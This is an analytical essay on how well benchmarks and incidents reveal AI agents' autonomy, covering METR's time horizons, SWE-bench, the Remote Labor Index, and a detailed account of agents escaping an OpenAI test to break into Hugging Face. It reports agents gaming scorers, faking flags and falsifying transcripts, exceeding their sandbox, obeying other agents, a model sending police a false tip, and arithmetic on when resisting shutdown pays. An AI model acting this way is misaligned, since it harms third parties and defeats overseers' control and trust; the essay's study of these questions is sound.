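Most AI benchmarks use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easily verified, as Understanding AI points out in a discussion of METR's chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls many of METR's tasks extremely unrealistic. It adds that METR's original paper acknowledged this and listed five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, including automatic scoring.

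Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be scored automatically, which are also the tasks that benchmarks tend to use. It may take a year to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. A model could improve slowly at work like that while its benchmark scores rose quickly.

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs, and METR's employees considered none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

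The philosophy result is easier to interpret because it includes a human comparison. The other result depends on what METR's staff would find useful, and they may be hard to please. A score of zero would be easier to interpret alongside the share of human proposals that the same staff would accept. Still, the staff design evaluations for a living, and the task is part of the AI research that an autonomous agent would have to do.

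METR now limits its own claims accordingly. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on a contest in training a small language model quickly, where the score is easy to measure. METR thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. (Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.)

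Data from inside AI companies provide another check, because the tasks are work that somebody needed done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's own research and where their performance is uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a model once it is trained. A program can test inference code fairly well, so these results don't fit a simple division between work that is easy to score and work that is hard to score.

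Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from the OpenAI data and similar figures from Google that time horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. Naam estimates from general capability scores that the best models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale by 1 September 2026. Naam's central estimates from the companies' internal data are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the METR-scale estimate is 133 and 177 times as long, respectively.

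The gap is probably real, but those multiples are shaky. The 26.7 hours was converted from a different index, not measured by METR. Critics have also told Naam that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible, which could matter a lot at the 80% level. If a quarter of the tasks at every length are impossible, an agent that completes all the others succeeds 75% of the time and has no 80% horizon. The 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, which doesn't depend on any conversion, suggests a much smaller gap at the 50% level.

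### Code that passes its tests

Automatic scoring should work best in software, but METR has measured how far it can mislead even there. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems that users reported in 12 open-source software projects. An agent receives the code and the report and must write a fix, which counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. In a real project, a maintainer would also read the fix and decide whether to merge it into the official version.

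For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 fixes by AI agents. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each fix.

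Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's fixes for 34% of the problems it attempted, its adjusted score is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests. Some rejected fixes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the reported problem. Fixes from the newer Anthropic models more often failed only on code quality, a less serious fault.

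Scores from maintainers also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from the tests. METR considers this weak evidence. The difference shrinks to about 4 points, with a large margin of error, if only models that led the field at release are included. It also reverses in one of the three projects.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers of open-source projects sometimes write tests to check one particular change, not every valid solution. A benchmark that borrows such tests will reject some good code. METR looked for this in its sample and found it in only one of 27 problems, so it can't explain much of the gap there.

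METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and try again, and better prompts might have fixed many of the style problems. These points are a fair defence of an agent that works with a maintainer, but they don't apply to the overnight agent that publishes its repairs before anyone reads them, because customers get its first attempt.

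All five models are now old, and their successors may do better. Some evidence suggests that agents have become more useful in practice. METR found in early 2025 that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers, but its *Progress Report* (2026) reports newer data that suggest a material speed-up. METR can't tell how large the speed-up is, partly because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to accelerate.

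### Work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index applies the maintainer's test to a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and Scale Labs built it from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web design. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* counts 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or an average of $600 per project.

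Each project has a client's brief, the client's files and the work a paid professional delivered. The agent gets the brief and the files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good, with no credit for partial work.

One project was to make a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, plus realistic images of it in two colours of gold. Another was to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, given only a voice recording. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how three newer models did on these two projects. It also reports the rates below, except the one in the last row, which comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).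 The project counts assume that every model attempted all 240 projects.

| Agent's model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent when the index came out, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort | 41.3% | 99 |

In a little over a year, the best result rose from six projects to about 99. With 240 projects, chance could move the latest figure by around six percentage points either way, much less than the rise. In Anthropic's own table, the next-best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, score about 21%.

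The increase reflects changes in the test set-up as well as better models. For the three models from GPT-5.5 to Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety used stronger scaffolds and gave the agents a computer with more than 30 professional programs. The agents had up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results, because agents tend to overrate their own work. Comparing 2.5% with 15.8% is therefore reasonable for an assessor who wants to know what agents can do now, but it overstates how much the models alone improved.

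The index also provides a direct test of whether automatic scoring could replace human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The center adjusted the judge until its overall acceptance rate for four older systems matched the human evaluators' rate, then tried it on two newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people had accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people had accepted 8.3%. It ranked the models almost correctly but greatly overrated the new ones. A company that relies on one AI agent to approve another's work could make the same mistake, and the error would grow with each upgrade.

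METR's time-horizon method doesn't work on this index because it requires agents to fail more often on tasks that take people longer. On these projects, the success rate stays flat or even rises slightly with length. The agents couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they took minutes to make some digital art that takes a person hours. An assessor therefore couldn't use even a very accurate 40-hour horizon in software to predict which week-long architecture projects an agent could finish.

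Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on nearly three in five projects, but the low scores of 2025 no longer support the claim that agents can do almost no paid work. In these projects, as in METR's tasks, someone has already decided what to ask for and written it down. Freelance work suits this format because the client has to explain the job to a stranger, whereas an employee's work often depends on knowing colleagues, remembering last year's decisions and noticing that the brief is wrong.

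Some employers also care about how the work gets done. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) examined 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks using a language model whose reliability was checked by experts. They looked for benchmarks that use realistic public-sector tasks, link them into processes where one step depends on another, and include cost and fairness in their scores. No benchmark met all their criteria. An agent that matched a professional's accuracy on benefit claims could still be unusable if it treated similar applicants differently, which an accuracy score would not show.

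### Successes that don't count

For one project on the index, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking image made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Anyone who looked only at the image would have marked the job as well done. An evaluator had to open the 3D file and compare it with the image to catch the fake.

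This is reward hacking. On a benchmark with automatic scoring, an agent can do the equivalent by editing the tests or finding the answer key. The scoring program records a success, which counts toward the agent's time horizon unless somebody reads the record of the run.

Some arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Take the imaginary agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, and suppose that one in five of its recorded successes, at every task length, turns out to be illegitimate. Its real success rate is then 0.8 × p(t). For that to equal one half, p(t) must be 0.625, which means log-odds of ln(0.625/0.375) = 0.51. At 0.6 per doubling, the agent reaches this level 0.85 doublings below 12 hours:

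corrected 50% horizon = 12 × 2^(−0.85) ≈ 6.7 hours.

The 80% horizon no longer exists, because even an agent that passed every test would have earned only 80% of its passes honestly, and the fitted curve never reaches 100%. The error would be larger if cheating were more common on long tasks, where honest success is harder. The reliability of a published horizon therefore depends on how well reviewers checked for cheating, and an assessor should ask how many successes they read and how they scored the ones they rejected.

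METR uses AI monitors to find runs in which an agent cheated or deliberately underperformed, and says it has improved them. In tests of monitoring, METR gave agents a second, unrelated task to carry out alongside the assigned one, and had another model try to detect the second task from the record of the run. Detection depended on how strong the monitoring model was relative to the agent's model. This is a problem for anyone testing the best available model, because no stronger model exists to monitor it.

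The amount of cheating seems to vary enormously between models. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Across 25 scenarios, the security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) recorded cheating in 0.8% of runs by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% by Claude Fable 5.2, and 62.8% by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. An assessor can't subtract these percentages from a benchmark score, because they measure how often agents cheat in Gray Swan's scenarios, not what share of the successes on another test were illegitimate. But they are a reason to review some models' successes much more closely than others'.

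### Tests that leave the goal open

Like METR's tasks, SWE-bench and the Remote Labor Index give the agent its goal, so even perfect scores would not be evidence that it chooses its own goals.

Long business simulations leave more decisions to the agent. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each step was easy, but a run could exceed 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so the agent had to stay consistent for a long time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that collapsed after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in what the researchers call a "meltdown" loop. The collapses didn't coincide with the model running out of room for its earlier text.

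Those models are far behind current ones, so the results are weak evidence of what agents can manage today. The design is still useful because nobody tells the agent what to do each day. But the agent was assigned the goal of making money by running a business, even though it is free to choose how.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, removed the task as well. The scaffold called a model repeatedly, let it keep notes and fed its output back to it. Szeider ran this 18 times with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google. The agents settled into one of three patterns: planning and carrying out projects over many cycles, methodically investigating their own thinking, or developing theories about their own nature. The pattern depended heavily on the model, and some models followed the same one in every run.

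These agents chose what to work on in a way that no agent in METR's tests does. It is much less clear that they had goals of their own. A scaffold that keeps calling a model will get some output whether or not the model has a goal, and training could have left each model with a habit it falls back on when it has no task, much as the grid-walking model had apparently learned to fetch keys. With an average of three runs per model, a pattern that appears in every run could also be partly luck.

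A more demanding test would be to give the same agent an ordinary assignment afterwards and see whether it neglected the assignment to return to its earlier project. If it dropped the project at once, "filling the time" would be enough to explain the earlier behavior. If it kept going back, across unrelated assignments and without any instruction in its notes to do so, there would be a much stronger case that it had chosen the goal itself.

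Even that test could miss an unwelcome goal, because the agent might not pursue it until the test was over. METR says that AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them and that they behave better as a result. It is considering methods for detecting when a model is reasoning about being tested, and highly realistic simulations, though it doesn't know whether such simulations are feasible. It may also explore how companies could track and investigate worrying behaviour in real use.

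## Judging whether a system acted on its own initiative in an incident

A system that behaves well during a test may behave differently elsewhere, so incidents can provide evidence that tests miss. But reports of "rogue" AI often fail to distinguish an agent that lacked approval from one that chose its own means or its own end. Six questions help an assessor tell these apart:

1. What did people assign to the system?
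2. What did they permit it to do?
3. What did it do beyond that?
4. What reasons do its records show?
5. Could it have asked a person, and did it try?
6. Does the behaviour recur, and under what conditions?

A system that breaks a rule to finish an assigned task has chosen only how to do the task. If it also had a goal of its own, that goal should show up in its behavior on unrelated tasks, where pursuing it doesn't help finish the work.

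### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026) and announced this the next day. A week later, employees of AI companies published an open letter about the pace of development.

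METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, sent three investigators to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the other 5% to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The instructions told the agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt, so outsiders have to rely on this description.

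Many of the tasks had no solution. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI permitted the agents to attack the program in their own task, but intended them to work without internet access or contact with each other. Instead, about 1,200 agents shared an unsanctioned channel, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

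Within hours of finding the channel, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They then spent days trying to make it look as if they had obtained their flags properly, because they expected an automatic scorer to check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed by just submitting them. In July, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that the agents had obtained information that helped them score higher. OpenAI later said that the effort did not improve their scores.

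The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour with the most new arrivals. An agent could have several reasons, and the table gives the main ones.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
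| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These reasons come from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. This text can leave out or misstate what caused the behaviour, so it is better evidence that the agents had registered the limits of their assignment than of why they exceeded them. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

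None of the agents tried to report the problem to a person. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering it. Some of these agents wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they had no way to do it. There was no user in the conversation to ask, but agents that had spent days looking for ways around the scorer did not look for a way to contact a person.

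### Was the attack a means to the assigned goal?

In its technical report, OpenAI describes the agents' actions as a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. On this account, people gave the agents their goal, but the agents chose unacceptable ways to pursue it.

One agent that coordinated much of the cheating assigned others to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in the test. When they found none, the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack. This is some evidence that it wanted access to Hugging Face as a means to another goal, because otherwise the result would have given it no reason to stop. The evidence is weak, though, because the coordinator's transcript ends shortly afterwards.

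Whether the agent was still pursuing its assigned goal depends on how we describe the assignment. If OpenAI's assignment was "pass this test", learning how to fool the scorer was a means to that goal. If it was "break into this program through this weakness", an agent that had concluded this was impossible and was trying to fake the break-in had stopped pursuing the assignment. The instructions fit the narrower description better, since they ruled out other approaches.

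### Had the agents learned to pursue a score?

When a task is impossible, an agent trying to do it as specified has a reason to stop and report the problem, while an agent trying to score has a reason to cheat. These goals usually call for the same actions, so an impossible task is a way to tell them apart. The agents on the channel mostly cheated, and many continued for days after they had the right answer.

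OpenAI found a possible origin for this behavior in a training run that contributed to the research model. Complex forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files or the scoring code, became more common during the run, and training then reinforced them. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the incident. If it did, the behavior would be a case of reward hacking that persisted outside training.

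A drive to score does not easily explain why some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs or ruin their tasks, so that others could learn from the results. Many of these agents already expected to fail, because they had seen a flag obtained by cheating and thought the scorer would notice. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to stop early after writing that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". But agents also shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and the investigators did not notice any that tried to benefit from others' work without contributing.

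Helping other agents is the closest the agents in this incident came to choosing their own goal. One agent wrote that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Two other explanations could account for this behaviour without the agents having chosen the goal themselves. OpenAI trains some of its models to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them, and it believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from that training. The agents were also responding to requests and orders on the channel. For example, one agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

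Under OpenAI's Model Spec, such messages have no authority by default, so the agent should not have treated this one as permission. That mistake is evidence of poor judgement about whom to obey, which is different from choosing its own goal. The case that it chose its own goal would be stronger if the same model kept neglecting unrelated jobs to help other agents that hadn't asked.

A further experiment could help distinguish a drive to score from a fixation on the task by giving agents an impossible task and telling them that an accurate report of the problem would earn full marks. A model that pursues the score should report the problem, while one fixated on capturing the flag should keep trying. OpenAI may soon have relevant evidence, because it is now training models with graders that reward them for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

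### Was it a failure of OpenAI's security?

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. It acknowledges in its technical report that an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier run of the same test, in which agents were again communicating through a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI later concluded that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had applied such monitoring to this test.

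The environment was also less isolated than OpenAI intended. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI contractor, told Booth that such environments are "notoriously insecure" and that this one was not truly sealed off because the agents could connect to a service for downloading software.

ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports some sceptics' argument that the outcome was unsurprising because people at OpenAI had turned off safeguards for the test. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, noted that stories about dangerous models also help OpenAI raise money. This incentive is a good reason to read the company's interpretation carefully, but it gives little reason to doubt the attack itself, which Hugging Face had reported before anyone connected it to OpenAI.

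Poor security explains why the agents got out and why it took so long to stop them, but not why they tried to get out. Other agents could have exploited the same weaknesses but declined to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". A security failure is therefore compatible with either account of the agents' goals, and an assessor can blame the operator and still examine the model.

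The evidence best fits agents that acted without approval, chose their own methods and worked towards a passing score instead of the task as specified. Training probably encouraged this. The records do not show that the agents came to the test with an unrelated goal.

### What the investigators could not check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site over three visits. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, one of which OpenAI asked them to add, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The explanation that training taught the agents to pursue a score therefore relies heavily on OpenAI's account.

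The investigators could not run the research model that drove the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

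The investigators' findings changed when they got access to more transcripts. The roughly 285 available on their first two visits covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300 and the coverage to a little over 90%. The investigators discovered only then that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, which they found in at least 96 transcripts. These cases were all small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

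Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the analysis. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had deliberately given a malicious change a harmless description. The counts of the agents' reasons come from this kind of analysis, and the investigators had no time to check them in detail. A finding of 97 out of 100 would still hold after quite a few errors, but the number of agents classified as helping others, reported as 21, could easily be 10 or 40.

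### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of one of these actions. Anthropic had given Claude Haiku 4.5 the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved killing, with a form for sending information to the police. It submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the website contained no description.

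Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign in to websites, open accounts, give personal details, buy anything or make destructive submissions, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. A false tip about a killing is arguably destructive, since it can waste investigators' time and distress a family, but the model would have had to recognise that submitting a harmless-looking form could do harm.

Unlike the agents at OpenAI, this model had been asked to invent its own tasks. It picked the goal of sending a tip, but it did so because its assignment required it to pick something. The simplest explanation is that it filled in a form as an example of what a visitor might do, without taking account of the real people who would receive it. The published account doesn't include the model's reasoning, so this is a guess. One submission can't show that the model had any interest in misleading the police.

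Oversight was slow here too. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the notification email went to spam and that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

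Other incidents in Anthropic's October report look more like the one at OpenAI. Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to get data that a website offered only for a fee. In those cases, the models got past a barrier, whereas the tip went through a form open to anyone. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

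Anthropic had already investigated a separate set of incidents from its cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that models including Claude Mythos 5 gained unauthorised access to real systems, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. An obvious defence is that the models took the real systems for part of a simulation.

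In one test, Anthropic edited the transcript of an incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm, so a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain what it did. But Anthropic also found that the models kept trying throughout to solve the exercises they had been given, did not coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence, and in some cases tried to stop the task. These incidents show models choosing their own means to an assigned goal more clearly than the attack on Hugging Face does, because the agents in that attack had turned to faking success.

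### From incidents to a tendency

An incident shows that a system can do something, but not how often it would. Of the 533 agents that had been on the channel for at least four hours before the Hugging Face attack began, over 90% quickly joined the attack. But OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and if there were 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of the total. Neither percentage measures how often the model would join such an attack in general, because most agents on the channel had impossible tasks, and many of the other agents never found the channel.

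The rate also depends on the deployment. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the scaffold and standing instructions of the public version of ChatGPT. This is reassuring for ChatGPT's users, but less so for a developer's own research, where models often run without those protections.

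Similar behaviour has appeared elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five did so and that most would not admit it when asked. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes another UK evaluation, in which agents built on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online. These results suggest that the July attack was not peculiar to one research model, though most come from tests that ask an agent to hack something.

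Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) used ordinary programming problems in which one of the tests that checked the agent's code was faulty. An agent could stay honest by reporting the fault or by submitting correct code that the faulty test would reject. It cheated if it wrote code to pass that test, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

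Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, with a shared file showing each teammate's previous submission and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, 33% cheated (133 of 408), although the file was still empty and there was nobody to copy. A further experiment showed that the increase came from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received the same sentence and an empty file, 44% cheated (30 of 68). Although the rule against cheating had not changed, the agents responded to the new information about what would be accepted, much as the agents at OpenAI acted on what they expected from a scorer.

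Other agents' behaviour had an even larger effect. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the agents continued to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The records from OpenAI can't establish this kind of influence, because hundreds of agents may have joined the attack independently after seeing the same opportunity. In Vaid's experiments, the researcher controlled what each agent saw, which is good reason to think that seeing other agents cheat caused the cheating.

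Gray Swan's tracker measures cheating on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test covers 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

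The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan recorded a cheating rate of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. How much a capable agent cheats therefore depends on the model and the conditions. The low rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also suggests that developers can reduce cheating, although the tracker can't show whether OpenAI's response to the July attack caused that low rate.

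A low rate for one agent can still be a problem for a large team. If each of n agents cheats independently with probability r, the chance that at least one of them cheats is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

At Astra's rate of 0.8%, the chance that at least one agent cheats is about 12% for a team of 16 and 87% for a team of 256. At the 4.1% that Gray Swan recorded for Claude Fable 5.2, the chance for a team of 16 is 49%. These figures assume that the team's tasks tempt agents to cheat about as often as Gray Swan's scenarios do, and they count only the first cheat. If other agents can see and copy it, as they did in Vaid's experiments, tests of single agents will underestimate how much a team cheats. Someone who plans to run hundreds of agents together should therefore test them together and include some impossible tasks.

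## Testing the argument from autonomy to catastrophe

An agent that cheats on a programming exercise does little harm. Some researchers nevertheless think that much more capable agents could take control away from people permanently. Their argument has five premises:

1. Developers will build highly capable agents and give them wide reach.
2. Some of these agents will pursue ends that their makers did not intend.
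3. For a great many ends, an agent does better if it has more resources, more influence and continued operation.
4. People may not notice or correct the problem in time.
5. The resulting harm could be irreversible.

The conclusion depends on all five, so doubts about them multiply. Suppose someone gives the premises probabilities of 90%, 50%, 60%, 40% and 50%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The probability of the whole chain is then

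0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 5.4%.

These numbers are invented, but they show how disagreement about one premise affects the total. If a reader thinks people would almost always notice in time and replaces the 40% with 4%, the total falls to about 0.5%. Even a 0.5% risk may be too high to accept if the harm is permanent.

### The evidence for each premise

**Capable agents with wide reach.** Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* that developers would keep building systems that work out their own methods, affect the world directly and plan over long periods. Such systems save money because they need less human attention, and they can find solutions that people would miss. The paper also gave military rivalry, scientific prestige and weak regulation as reasons. One of its examples was AutoGPT, a program that chained together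 calls to GPT-4. The prediction has held up well, since agents can now finish some tasks that take a person a working week. People still decide how far an agent can reach, though, because somebody has to give it the passwords, accounts and machines.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an AI system could come to pursue ends nobody intended. In goal misspecification, people state a goal badly and the system pursues it in a way they didn't mean. In goal misgeneralisation, the goal is stated well, but the system learns a different one that happened to produce the same behaviour in training. For example, a coding agent might learn to pass tests instead of making programs work.

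Plenty of evidence, including the attack on Hugging Face, shows that agents use methods their makers reject. The evidence that they pursue lasting goals nobody assigned is much weaker. The argument doesn't strictly require agents to choose their own goals, since a badly stated assignment could also lead to catastrophe. But it does require a goal that outlasts the task, because an agent whose only goal is to pass today's test has no use for power afterward.

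**Resources, influence and survival.** An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced systems would protect their goals from modification, with exceptions that would want to change their own goals, and that advanced systems would also tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general idea instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His list of these goals also includes better reasoning and better technology. A companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not care about people.

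A small calculation shows when an agent would have a reason to resist being switched off. Suppose it has a 90% chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running and a 20% chance if someone shuts it down, and that the chance of a shutdown is 10%. Its overall chance of success is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83%.

If the agent could prevent the shutdown for certain, its chance of success would rise from 83% to 90%. But if people catch it trying with probability q, and shut it down for that, its chance is 0.9 − 0.7q, which is better than 83% only if q is below 10%. Whatever the two success rates are, as long as the agent does better running than not, resisting improves its chance only when it is less likely to be caught than to be shut down anyway. An agent could therefore cooperate under close supervision and resist under loose supervision without any change in its goal.

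Bostrom's own qualifications support this. An agent may not find it worthwhile to gather resources if it lacks the technology to use them efficiently, or if rivals of similar power already hold them. But Bostrom also argues that even a modest goal might not limit how many resources an agent seeks. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check that it had really made 32, since each check would make it slightly more certain. Bostrom adds that this would happen only if the agent had nothing better to do and lost nothing by acquiring more resources. A small penalty for each check would stop it, although nobody knows how to instil one reliably through training.

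In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that arguments of this kind need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If anything that raises the probability of success counts, then nearly everything is instrumentally useful to some degree. A million dollars might raise a coding agent's chance of fixing a test from 99% to 99.1%, but such a small gain gives the agent little reason to steal the money.

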